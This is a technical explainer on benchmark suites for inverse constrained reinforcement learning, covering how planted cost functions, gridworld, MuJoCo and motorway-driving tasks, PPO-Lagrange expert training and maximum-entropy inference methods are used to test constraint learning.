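# Benchmark suites for inverse constrained reinforcement learning with known cost functions

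## What constraint inference is and why a benchmark sets the true constraint itself

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an expert's constraints, meaning rules about which situations or actions are off limits. An ICRL method infers these from a record of the expert's behaviour and a statement of the expert's goal. It is intended mainly for robots and self-driving cars, where skilled people follow rules that nobody has written down in a form a program could use. For example, drivers follow more closely in slow, crowded traffic and drop back at speed or in bad weather, but few could state the distance they keep as a formula.

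A benchmark suite for ICRL is a collection of simulated tasks for comparing ICRL methods. Each task's designer builds in the true constraint, and so knows it before any method runs.

### Reward, cost and limit

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, and the standard model of its task is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state, such as the position and joint angles of a robot, and picks an action, such as a torque on each joint. The transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each possible next state. The reward function gives the step's score. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in every state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by following a policy. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward,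 usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c, which puts a price of zero or more on each pair of state and action, and a limit ε on the expected total cost. The agent now has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \epsilon,$$

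where π is the policy, r the reward, and s and a the state and action at time t. The usual way to solve this is to fold the cost into the reward. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and the weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, goes up while the policy overspends and comes down when it has room to spare.

Since costs are never negative, if the limit ε is zero, the policy may never reach a state-action pair that carries a cost. This is a hard constraint. If ε is above zero, the constraint is soft, and the policy may incur some cost as long as the average stays under the limit. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, give the example of a rule against using more than 3 units of energy. A hard constraint applies the rule to every trajectory, while a soft one applies it to the average, so a run may use 5 units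 if enough other runs use less. They favor soft constraints because a policy in an environment with random transitions can rarely reduce the chance of a violation to zero, so a hard limit wrongly describes what even a careful expert does.

### The same problem run backwards

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) introduces the inverse problem with a cartoon. An agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly, and two bridges lead there. The lower bridge is shorter, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator in which the agent trains has no lion, so an agent that simply maximises reward there learns to take the lower bridge. When it first does so in the real world, the lion eats it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge.

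The lion's effect can be detected because the expert earned less reward than it could have. Without any concept of a lion, a learner that knows the reward can calculate that the lower bridge would have earned more, observe that the expert never used it, and conclude that something about the lower bridge rules it out.

In the general problem, the learner receives the reward function, the limit ε, a set of expert trajectories and the nominal environment, which is the simulator without the constraint. It has to find a cost function that makes the expert's behaviour optimal, so that solving the CMDP formed by adding this cost to the nominal environment should produce the expert's trajectories. Gaurav and colleagues point out that multiplying the cost and the limit by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged, so they fix the limit in advance and learn only the cost.

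The nominal environment can be much more permissive than any real system. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), whose approach many later methods extend, describes a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may face a speed limit of 100 km/h and have an engine that manages only 4 m/s². Both limits would appear in the car's trajectories as states and actions that never occur, so ICRL does not distinguish the legal limit from the physical one.

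### Why not learn a reward instead

Inverse reinforcement learning, which is older and better known than ICRL, assumes an expert with no constraints and recovers the reward the expert was maximising. It could handle the lion too, by learning a reward that penalises the lower bridge, and the result would look the same on the original task.

A learner that infers a ban and one that infers a penalty can behave differently when the task changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two routes. The shorter route passes through a certain spot and earns 10, while the longer route avoids the spot and earns 9. The expert always takes the longer route. One learner concludes that the spot is forbidden. Another concludes that passing through it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5, which reduces the shorter route's total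 to 8.5. Both learners now copy the expert. If the reward for the longer route then drops to 8, the first learner still takes it, but the second switches to the shorter route because 8.5 is more than 8. The original demonstrations fit both explanations. The ban is the better inference if there is a lion on the spot, and the penalty is better if the expert merely disliked the shorter route by a fixed amount.

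That ambiguity is also the main reason researchers give the learner the reward. Gaurav and colleagues point out that one can hardly tell from behaviour alone whether an expert is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. A walker who takes the upper bridge may fear the lower one or may like the view. Inferring the reward alone is already difficult because, as Scobee and Sastry note, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Inferring both functions is harder still, and giving the learner the reward narrows the search to the constraint.

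Anwar and colleagues add a practical argument for learning constraints. Most tasks have the form "do this, but do not do that". Designers can often write down the first part easily, such as reaching the destination quickly or covering as much distance as possible, but they struggle to specify the second, so that is the part worth learning.

Assuming that the reward is known is still a strong assumption. If the stated reward leaves out something the expert cares about, such as comfort, a learner that relies on it may well infer a constraint where the expert only has a preference. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) lists a fully known reward as one of two restrictive assumptions in earlier work, the other being that all demonstrations come from a single type of expert. Its method groups trajectories and learns separate reward weights for each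 group, along with constraints that all the groups share. Most of the field still assumes a known reward. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) does so in its main setting and leaves the unknown-reward case to an appendix.

### The loop that most methods share

Most ICRL algorithms alternate between two steps, which Gaurav and colleagues call policy optimisation and constraint adjustment. In the first, the learner trains a policy to maximise reward under its current guess at the constraint. In the second, it compares that policy's behaviour with the expert's and revises the guess.

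The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates the process with a gridworld, a map of square cells through which an agent moves one step at a time. In the first round, the learner has no constraint, so it plans the direct path from start to goal. The expert takes a different path, so the learner infers that a region crossed only by its own path must be infeasible, and closes it. In the second round, the learner plans a new path that avoids the closed region but still differs from the expert's, so it closes another region. The rounds continue until the learner's path matches the expert's.

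A robot with continuous joint angles has no grid cells to close off, so a neural network usually assigns a cost to each state or state-action pair instead. The revision step trains the network to raise the cost where the learner goes and the expert does not, and to keep it low where the expert goes. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the learned constraint as a classifier that separates the learner's states from the expert's. The loop is slow because each round contains a full reinforcement learning problem. The learner may also break the true constraint many times while it explores, which is harmless in a simulator but a serious objection to using the method anywhere else.

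The loop stops when the learner's behaviour matches the expert's. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their loop converges to a policy that generates the expert's trajectories, provided no other policy earns the same reward as the expert. (Their practical algorithm lacks this guarantee, though it still converged in their experiments.) This does not prove that the learned cost equals the true one. A learner could match the expert by forbidding everything the expert never did, which is why most methods add some preference for small constraints. Zhang and colleagues list the lack of theoretical guarantees of accurate recovery, of which there are few, among the weaknesses of existing ICRL methods. Researchers therefore have to rely largely on experiments to test whether a method finds the right constraint, and they need a known constraint to compare the result with.

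### Why human data cannot supply the answer

ICRL is meant to infer people's unwritten rules, but recordings of people cannot show whether a method has inferred them correctly. Suppose that a method, given motorway recordings, infers that drivers never come within 20 metres of the car ahead. This cannot be checked against the drivers' actual constraint, which appears nowhere in the data and which the drivers may not know themselves. Testing whether the learned constraint predicts further recordings is not enough, because several different constraints can predict the same driving. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as their reason for not using real-world datasets as expert demonstrations.

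Their remedy is to plant the constraint:

1. The designer takes a simulated task and writes a cost function into it, typically 1 for a step that breaks the rule and 0 for any other. This is the true constraint.
2. An expert agent trains with full access to that cost, and the designer records its trajectories.
3. The learner receives the trajectories, the reward and the nominal environment, with the cost function removed.
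4. The designer scores what comes back against the cost function from step 1.

The benchmark hides the true constraint from the learner and uses it to evaluate what was learned. Anwar and colleagues had already scored their method this way, counting violations of a constraint that the training algorithm never saw. A known cost function also makes it possible to distinguish two opposite errors. Over-constraining means forbidding what the true constraint allows, and under-constraining means allowing what it forbids. A learner that over-constrains may never violate the true constraint, so an evaluator who looked only at violations might judge it a success.

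Setting the true constraint also lets the designer control how many demonstrations violate it. Using a trained expert, the designer can make 20% of the demonstrations contain violations, then 50%, and see how the learned constraint changes. In human recordings, both the true constraint and the share of violations are unknown.

Human data can be used to test constraint inference when the constraint is a physical object. Scobee and Sastry used recordings of 16 volunteers walking to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from walks without the obstacle, divided the floor into one-foot squares and used their method to infer which squares were off limits. It detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. The researchers could count these errors only because they knew where the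 obstacle was. Few of the rules that make ICRL attractive can be measured so directly.

### What planting costs in realism

The drawback of using trained agents as experts is that they are a poor substitute for people. The best evidence comes from imitation learning, a related field where an agent copies an expert without separating reward from constraint. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices, and found that the ranking of those choices depended on where the demonstrations came from. For example, the best formula for the training signal was different for demonstrations from trained agents than for demonstrations from people. Their human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, but the finding is directly relevant to inverse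 constrained reinforcement learning, where researchers rank algorithms almost entirely on artificial experts. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) reports a smaller result that supports this: the comparison methods appeared unable to learn a lunar-landing game from human demonstrations at all, in results averaged over three training runs.

The rules that benchmark designers set are also simpler than real ones. In the robot tasks of Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the constraint is a limit on one coordinate that the robot must not cross, and they present these tasks as a step towards harder ones. Their driving task is more realistic in that it builds the surrounding traffic from recordings of German motorways. But the designers still chose the limits, a top speed of 40 m/s and a gap of at least 20 m, and a trained agent provides the demonstrations.

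Tests on physical robots are rare and seldom produce a comparable score. *ILCL* (2025), which learns rules about the order of events, reports violation rates averaging 7.8% in simulated tasks whose constraints were set in advance, but only qualitative results from its real-robot experiment, in which the robot puts a peg in a shallow hole. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that the field's test beds are mostly simulations and that few studies have examined how learned constraints carry over to real control.

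Within those limits, researchers use the suites to study three questions. The first is identifiability, or whether demonstrations contain enough information to distinguish the true constraint from others that would have produced the same behaviour. The second is how much the learner misjudges the constraint when the expert makes mistakes or sometimes violates it. The third is transfer, or whether a constraint learned in a source environment still keeps an agent safe and useful in a target environment with different dynamics or a different reward.

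## Choosing an environment and making the expert demonstrations

The user first has to choose how large an environment to test in. In a small gridworld, they can draw the learned constraint next to the true one and compare them cell by cell. A simulated robot's state can contain more than a hundred numbers, so nobody can draw the whole learned constraint, but success there is better evidence that a method would work on a real machine. Training also takes longer in larger environments. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, one run takes 2 to 4 hours on a robot task and 10 to 12 hours on a driving task, so it makes sense to debug a method in a gridworld first.

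### Gridworlds and mazes

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, has to reach the bottom-right corner, and can step to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally. Its reward is minus the distance it travels, so it prefers short paths. The true constraint forbids certain cells, moves (such as the diagonal step up and to the left) and features. A feature is a label, "green" or "blue", that the agent picks up by acting in particular cells, so forbidding a label rules out every cell that carries it. The grid tests whether a method can work out what kind of rule the expert is following, as well as where the rule applies.

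Anwar and colleagues designed LapGridWorld to test whether a learned constraint can prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by doing something its designer did not want. The agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise around a rectangular track on an 11 by 11 grid, and earns 3 points each time it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar. The designer wants it to drive laps, and the expert does so clockwise, but an unconstrained agent earns more by stepping back and forth on one dollar tile. The dataset is a single demonstration of 200 steps.

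Liu and colleagues' benchmark has a smaller map of 7 by 7 cells, with four layouts of forbidden cells and a set of demonstrations for each. They use it to test whether a method recovers the smallest constraint that explains the expert's behaviour. A grid suits this test because every unnecessarily forbidden cell is visible on the map. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists other researchers' extensions of such grids, with random transitions or several types of constraint.

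A continuous maze is a useful intermediate step between a grid and a robot, because the method must handle continuous states and actions but a user can still plot the result as a map. Zhang and colleagues built four, called Obstacle, Wide, Disk and Zigzag, in which a point with momentum moves around a square. The state is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, and the reward is the negative distance to the goal minus a small penalty for effort. The forbidden regions include a disc, a shape with inward corners and obstacles attached to a wall. The true constraint depends only on position, but the learner is not given this information.

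### Robots with a limit on position

The five robot tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers commonly use for robot control. In each task, a standard simulated robot must not cross a line on the x-axis.

| Task | Numbers in state | Numbers in action | True constraint | Reward at each step | Longest episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 18 | 6 | x ≥ −3 | Distance moved, minus a penalty for large actions | 1,000 steps |
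| Blocked Ant (four legs) | 113 | 8 | x ≥ −3 | Distance from the origin, plus a bonus for staying balanced | 500 steps |
| Blocked Walker (two legs) | 18 | 6 | x ≥ −3 | Distance moved, minus a penalty for large actions | 500 steps, or until it falls |
| Blocked Swimmer (three segments) | 10 | 2 | x ≤ 0.5 | Distance moved, minus a penalty for large actions | 500 steps |
| Biased Pendulum (a pole on a cart) | 4 | 1 | x ≥ −0.015 | Between 0.1 and 1, highest on the left | 100 steps, or until the pole falls |

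The limit at −3 comes from Anwar and colleagues, who introduced it for Half-Cheetah and Ant and also changed the reward. The original tasks reward the robot only for moving forwards, while their versions reward distance in any direction. Both robots move backwards more easily, so an agent trained without the constraint tends to run backwards past the limit. With the original reward, it would have run forwards, away from the limit. The Swimmer moves forwards more easily, so its limit is on the other side.

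In the Biased Pendulum, the reward draws the agent towards the forbidden region. The cart earns 0.1 per step at x = 0 or anywhere to the right. The reward rises as the cart moves left, reaching 1 at x = −0.01 and remaining at 1 beyond that point. The forbidden region begins at −0.015. An agent with the exact limit can balance the pole between −0.015 and −0.01 and earn close to 100 points over an episode, while an agent whose constraint wrongly forbids everything left of zero can earn at most 10. An overly strict constraint therefore loses much more reward here than in Half-Cheetah, where the agent can run the other way.

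These thresholds are simple, but Liu and colleagues point out that the learner still has to work out which of its many inputs matters and where the threshold lies.

### Limits on speed and joints

The survey by Liu and colleagues lists ten MuJoCo tasks. Five are the position tasks above, and the other five limit how the robot moves:

- Limited-Speed Ant may not move faster than 0.5.
- Limited-Speed Walker may not move faster than 1.
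- Leg-Blocked Ant must keep the angular velocity of its legs at or below 1.
- Leg-Blocked Hopper, a one-legged robot, must keep the same quantity at or below 0.3.
- Crippled Walker must keep the size of its thigh angle at or below 0.6.

A speed or joint limit applies at every step, so the robot has to learn to move differently, whereas a position limit only closes off part of the floor. A robot that starts well away from the boundary is unaffected by it for most of an episode.

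Users should check these definitions in the code before comparing results, because tasks with similar names have different constraints in different papers. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the hopper's limit of 0.3 applies to the angle of its foot joint instead of the angular velocity of its leg. The same paper uses the name BlockedAnt for a position limit in one experiment and for a limit on joint velocities in another. The survey lists 18 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions for the hopper, the same as for the walker, while Zhang and colleagues list 11 and 3.

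### Driving on recorded motorways

The benchmark's driving tasks use motorway recordings from the HighD dataset. Liu and colleagues cut these into 3,041 scenarios, each shorter than 1,000 time steps. Each episode uses a randomly chosen scenario, and the agent controls one of its cars, called the ego car. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The agent has to reach its destination in time without leaving the road or hitting anything.

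The agent controls two numbers and observes 76 (78 according to the paper's appendix), including its speed and the distances to nearby vehicles. A real self-driving car could plausibly measure these features, which cover only part of the traffic situation. The environment looks random to the agent because drivers in the same situation may act differently and each reset brings a new scenario.

One version of the task limits the ego car's speed to 40 m/s (144 km/h), another requires a gap of at least 20 m to other cars, and a third imposes both limits. Gaurav and colleagues also use HighD with a gap constraint, and add an environment based on a related dataset, ExiD.

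### Checking that a constraint matters

A planted constraint is useful only if it changes what the expert does. In Scobee and Sastry's grid, the true constraint forbids the diagonal step up and to the left, but the agent is travelling from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and would hardly ever take that step anyway. The step's absence from the demonstrations is therefore little evidence of a ban, and their method did not infer one.

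Liu and colleagues check for this by training two agents on each task. One knows nothing of the constraint and simply maximises reward. The other knows the true constraint and tries to obey it. They look for three things:

- The uninformed agent should break the constraint. Otherwise the demonstrations would look much the same without it.
- The informed agent should be able to obey it. Otherwise there is no competent expert to record.
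- The informed agent should usually earn less reward. Otherwise there is little missing reward for the learner to notice.

Both driving tasks pass, because the uninformed agent breaks the limits to get more reward than the informed agent, which respects them. The designers chose these limits after several others failed.

They first tried speed limits of 30 m/s (108 km/h) and 35 m/s (126 km/h) to be closer to those of most countries. But the environment takes the ego car's starting speed from recordings made on motorways without a speed limit, so in many scenarios the car was already over the limit at the first time step. Every run of such a scenario counts as a violation whatever the agent does, so even the informed agent had a high violation rate.

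The gap constraint failed for a different reason. Drivers are commonly told to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 60 m at HighD's average speed of about 30 m/s. Liu and colleagues tried 60 m and then 40 m, but at both settings the informed agent drove badly because it had learned to keep its distance by frequently leaving the road.

The chosen gap of 20 m is about two-thirds of a second at average speed, a third of the usual two-second advice. The final limits reflect what a reinforcement learning agent could manage in this simulator as much as how people ought to drive. Real rules may also fail the test, because a careful driver obeys many rules that require no sacrifice on a typical journey. A suite built from constraints that do require one will make constraint inference look easier than it would be for those rules.

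### Training an expert with PPO-Lagrange

For the robot and driving tasks, Liu and colleagues train their experts with an algorithm called PPO-Lagrange. It combines the Lagrange multiplier λ with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that restricts how far one update can change the policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state, action, reward and true cost at every time step.
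2. Estimate two quantities for each recorded action. The reward advantage, $A^r$, is how much more reward followed the action than the policy usually collects from that state. The cost advantage, $A^c$, is the same comparison for cost. Two neural networks supply the usual values, one for reward and one for cost.
3. Change the policy so that actions with a high combined advantage, $A = A^r-\lambda A^c$, become more likely.
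4. Adjust λ according to how much cost the policy incurred.

In step 3, PPO maximises

$$\min\big[\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\omega,\,1+\omega)\,A\big],$$

where ρ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Clipping removes any benefit from pushing ρ outside the range from 1 − ω to 1 + ω, so one lucky run cannot pull the policy far off course. The algorithm also adds a small bonus for randomness, which keeps the agent exploring.

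Step 4 can take the form

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat{C}-\epsilon)\},$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the average cost of the recorded trajectories, ε is the limit and η is a step size. If the step size is 0.1, the limit is zero and the average trajectory costs 2, then λ rises from 1 to 1.2 and the next policy pays a fifth more for each violation. With a limit of zero, λ can never come down again, because costs are never negative. An early burst of violations can then leave a penalty so large that the agent becomes timid for the rest of training.

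Copying the pseudocode in Liu and colleagues' paper would introduce two sign errors. The pseudocode adds the cost advantage, which the formula above subtracts, and its update for λ lowers the penalty when the policy exceeds the cost limit. Both lines would be right if the cost function returned 1 for permitted steps, but the paper defines it as returning 1 for violations. The signs here agree with the objective in Anwar and colleagues' paper.

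The starting value and step size also need tuning for each robot. Anwar and colleagues start λ at 1 with a step size of 0.1 for Half-Cheetah, and at 0.1 with a step size of 1 for Ant. Liu and colleagues warn that methods of this kind are sensitive to both settings and do not guarantee that the final policy satisfies the constraint. They considered constrained policy optimisation, a more elaborate alternative, but judged it too slow for the learner, which must retrain its policy in every round. An expert needs training only once per task, so the slower algorithm may well be worth using there.

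### Experts for grids and mazes

In a gridworld the designer knows every transition probability and can compute a policy directly. Liu and colleagues use policy iteration with a Lagrange multiplier, or PI-Lagrange, which has three parts:

1. Evaluate the current policy π by solving for the value of each state,

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,\big[r-\lambda c(s)+\gamma V(s')\big],$$

where s′ is the next state and p its probability.

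2. Improve the policy by choosing, in every state, the action with the highest value on the right-hand side of that equation.
3. Run the policy, add up its true cost and adjust λ as before.

Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step and a shortcut through one forbidden cell saves two steps. Ignoring the discount factor, the agent takes the shortcut while λ is below 2 and the detour once λ is above 2. If the limit is zero, λ rises above 2 and stays there, and the expert always takes the detour. If the limit is half a violation per run, λ keeps rising and falling around 2, and the policy switches between the shortcut, which exceeds the limit, and the detour, which has no violations. Policy iteration picks a single action in each state, so it suits hard constraints much better than soft ones.

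Scobee and Sastry instead draw 100 demonstrations from a distribution that gives every permitted trajectory a probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where R is its total reward. A path one unit longer than another is about 2.7 times less likely, so their expert prefers short paths but often takes slightly longer ones. This is exactly the behaviour their inference method assumes, which gives the method an advantage it would not have with demonstrations from another source.

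A planner can also serve as the expert. Zhang and colleagues compute a shortest route through each maze with Dijkstra's algorithm on a 61 by 61 grid and use a simple controller to follow it. This avoids reinforcement learning, but the controller can cut corners and enter the forbidden region. When they tested the same kind of planner with full knowledge of the true constraint, the agent spent 1.8% to 6% of its time steps in that region in the three mazes with rectangular obstacles. A designer who uses a planner should therefore check the path the agent actually followed.

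### Recording demonstrations and discarding violations

Once the expert is trained, Liu and colleagues run it and check each run for violations until the episode ends. They keep the runs that never break the true constraint, set aside the rest, and continue until they have enough. Their code can also put the violating runs back in for experiments on imperfect experts. The number of runs needed varies widely. Anwar and colleagues used one trajectory for LapGridWorld, 10 of 1,000 steps each for Half-Cheetah, and 45 of 500 steps each for Ant.

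Discarding runs that violate the constraints distorts the data if the environment is random. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of making the agent slip into a forbidden cell. The expert may judge the risk worthwhile and take the action regularly. The filter removes every run in which the agent slipped, so the action looks safe in the remaining demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry describe a correction in an appendix. If an action leads to a forbidden state with probability p, the learner should treat that outcome as impossible and divide the probabilities of all other outcomes by 1 − p, to match their frequencies in the filtered data. In the example, an outcome with a true probability of 45% would appear 50% of the time.

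Filtering also conflicts with soft constraints, which allow some runs to incur cost. If the designer deletes those runs, the expert in the remaining data never incurs any cost, and a learner would be right to infer a hard constraint. To test soft constraints, the designer should keep every run and report the average cost.

### Why the experts may not be optimal

This procedure doesn't guarantee that the expert earns as much reward as the constraint allows. PPO-Lagrange can converge to a mediocre policy, and the filter checks only for violations, so a run that obeys the constraint but earns very little reward still enters the dataset. Liu and colleagues say that their demonstrations may be suboptimal. In some of their easier environments, agents trained with ICRL outperformed the PPO-Lagrange expert.

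A weak expert is a problem because ICRL treats reward the expert failed to collect as a sign of a constraint. A simulated cheetah that runs slowly because its training ended too early looks much like one obeying a speed limit. If the learner infers a speed limit, the benchmark counts this as the learner's error, although the designer's expert caused it.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this in the benchmark's own data. One of their methods uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which an optimal solution to a constrained problem normally has to satisfy, and looks for the threshold at which a demonstration comes closest to satisfying them. From a single Half-Cheetah trajectory, it estimated the limit at −2.98, almost exactly the true value of −3. From a single Ant trajectory, it estimated −2.05, and the researchers note that the Ant demonstrations fitted the conditions less well.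 The expert may be only part of the reason, since the method also had to learn the dynamics from that one trajectory, and the Ant's are presumably harder to learn.

A designer can train several experts from different random seeds and use the one with the highest reward among those that obey the constraint. Publishing that expert's average reward and its violation rate before filtering lets readers judge whether a learner that misses the expert's score has failed or was copying a poor example.

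### Offline datasets

So far the learner could run its own policy in the nominal environment and observe the resulting trajectories. An offline learner has no simulator, only stored data. It can learn little from the expert's trajectories alone about where a higher reward was available, so offline suites usually add a second dataset from other policies, some of which violate the constraint.

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (2024) introduced a suite of this kind, and Zhang and colleagues reused five of its MuJoCo tasks in October 2026. Each task has 50 expert trajectories, with about 50,000 transitions in total, and 200,000 suboptimal transitions. A transition consists of the state, action, reward and next state for one time step. Most episodes last 1,000 steps, but the hopper and walker can fall over early, so their trajectories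 vary in length.

| Task | Numbers in state and action | Forbidden when | Reward at each step | Suboptimal steps that break the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, limited speed | 27 and 8 | Forward speed exceeds 0.5 | Forward speed + 1, minus an action penalty | About 23% |
| Blocked Ant | 27 and 8 | Summed velocity of four joints exceeds 1 | Forward speed + 1, minus an action penalty | About 37% |
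| Blocked Hopper | 11 and 3 | Foot-joint angle exceeds 0.3 in either direction | Forward speed + 1, minus an action penalty | About 55% |
| Half-Cheetah with obstacle | 18 and 6 | x is below −3 | Speed in either direction, minus an action penalty | About 49% |
| Walker, limited speed | 17 and 6 | Forward speed exceeds 1 | Forward speed + 1, minus an action penalty | About 74% |

Zhang and colleagues report how often trajectories generated by their method break each constraint, and how many times higher that rate is than in the suboptimal dataset. The last column divides the first number by the second to get the rate in the dataset. This rate varies widely between tasks. In the walker task, three-quarters of the steps in the suboptimal dataset are violations, so a learner that labelled the whole dataset as forbidden would be right most of the time. In the limited-speed Ant task, it would be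 wrong for more than three-quarters of the steps.

The tasks also differ in how closely the reward is tied to the constraint. In both limited-speed tasks, the reward increases with the speed that the constraint restricts, so almost any attempt to get more reward leads towards a violation. In Half-Cheetah, a violation takes longer because the robot has to run for a while before its position crosses the line. When Zhang and colleagues generated short trajectories that were predicted to get more reward than the expert's, none of those for Half-Cheetah broke the constraint at the first step, but 83% were violating it by the last of 24 steps. A method that looks only one step ahead would miss this constraint.

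Zhang and colleagues object to the second, suboptimal dataset because collecting it on a real system would mean letting a machine behave dangerously. Their method learns the constraint from the expert data alone and generates examples of forbidden behaviour with a learned model of the dynamics. It still uses the suboptimal data later, to train the policy they use to evaluate the constraint. Anyone comparing offline methods should therefore report which dataset each method used at each stage.

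### Borrowing from forward safe-RL suites

Safe reinforcement learning, where the agent is given the cost and has to learn to keep it low, offers many more simulated tasks. Researchers call this the forward problem, as opposed to the inverse problem of inferring the cost. Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium are the best-known suites. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer suite inspired by Safety-Gymnasium. It runs the simulation on graphics processors and trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable suites that run on ordinary processors.

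These suites supply a reward and a cost for every task but no demonstrations, which forward algorithms don't need because they gather their own experience. Liu and colleagues cite the lack of demonstrations as one reason for building a separate benchmark. Researchers who used Safety Gym for constraint inference had to add constraints and generate expert data themselves, and it was often unclear how the quality of those data affected their results.

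A user can still turn a forward task into an inverse one by treating its published cost as the true constraint. CRAX is attractive for this because its constraints are more varied than a boundary the agent must not cross. They include hazards to avoid, a maximum height, and legs that must not touch the ground. CRAX also comes with seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO-Lagrange.

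In CRAX, a policy is safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25. This is a soft constraint, so the designer should not discard every run that incurs a cost. Tomilin and colleagues found that none of the seven algorithms was best on every task, so using the same one throughout will produce better experts on some tasks than on others.

### The state of the public code

Liu and colleagues released their benchmark's code with the paper, including the settings for each environment. *Uncertainty-aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) builds on that code, and its repository is a convenient starting point because the instructions cover the whole process. The repository offers expert data for download. It also has one script that trains a PPO-Lagrange expert on the true constraint and another that records the expert's trajectories, so a user can change the constraint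 or the noise level and make a new dataset.

The main difficulty is that the software is old. In November 2025 the instructions still specified Python 3.9, MuJoCo 2.1 and mujoco-py, an older Python interface to the simulator. The driving tasks also need CommonRoad, a separate package for simulated traffic. The repository had no numbered releases, so anyone publishing results should record the exact version of the code they used.

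Gaurav and colleagues' repository also requires MuJoCo 2.1. It contains saved expert data for its gridworlds, two tasks in which a cart balances a pole, and its robot and driving tasks. It includes only one of the HighD recordings, which is enough to run their driving experiment. Users have to request the full ExiD dataset, which is free for non-commercial purposes. The code for the 2024 offline suite uses JAX 0.4.23, a different numerical library, and has scripts for a gridworld, a point maze and the MuJoCo tasks. Users download the suite's dataset separately.

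The older tasks are still usable with some effort. In their October 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues compared part of their method with three of the original benchmark's algorithms on Blocked Half-Cheetah. They ran the five offline tasks on the robots in Gymnasium, a maintained collection of reinforcement learning environments. Using Gymnasium is probably easier for anyone starting now.

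## Running the algorithms that a suite compares

Once the demonstrations exist, the user runs several algorithms on them and compares the resulting constraints. Most of these algorithms share the two-step loop described earlier and differ mainly in how they revise the constraint. Several derive that step from the same statistical model of how an expert behaves.

### The maximum-entropy likelihood

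The model assumes that the expert prefers trajectories with more reward but doesn't always pick the best one. In a deterministic environment, the probability that an expert who obeys constraint C produces trajectory τ is

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z(C)},$$

where r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and the indicator $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if τ obeys C and 0 if it doesn't. Z(C) is the sum of the numerator over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how good the expert is at getting reward. At β = 0 the expert picks at random among the permitted trajectories, and as β grows it almost always picks the best. Researchers call this the maximum-entropy model because, of all distributions with the same average reward, it is the most random.

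In the two-bridge example, if crossing the lower bridge earns −4, crossing the upper one earns −6, and β is 1, an expert with no constraint would take the upper bridge 12% of the time. The chance that ten experts in a row would take it is then less than one in a billion, but it is 1 if the lower bridge is forbidden.

The rewards of the demonstrated trajectories are fixed, so a constraint can raise the likelihood only by shrinking Z(C). Scobee and Sastry show that the best constraint therefore rules out the trajectories an unconstrained expert would most probably have taken, but none that the expert did take. Applied literally, this rule would forbid every state and action missing from the demonstrations, so each method needs its own way to limit what it forbids.

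The formula is exact only when the environment is deterministic. When transitions are random, a trajectory's probability also depends on the transition probabilities, which the formula leaves out.

### Greedy search, one constraint at a time

Scobee and Sastry hold the search back by making it add constraints singly and stop early. Each candidate forbids one state, one action or one feature. The search starts with no constraints and repeats four steps:

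1. Compute how an expert would behave under the constraints found so far, and from that the share of trajectories that would break each candidate at least once.
2. Discard every candidate that any demonstration breaks.
3. Take the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. Check how much this candidate improves the match between predicted and demonstrated trajectories. If the improvement is at or below a threshold, stop without adding it. Otherwise add it and return to step 1.

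Step 4 measures the match with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The raw likelihood would be a poor stopping rule because it shrinks with each added demonstration, even when the fit is just as good.

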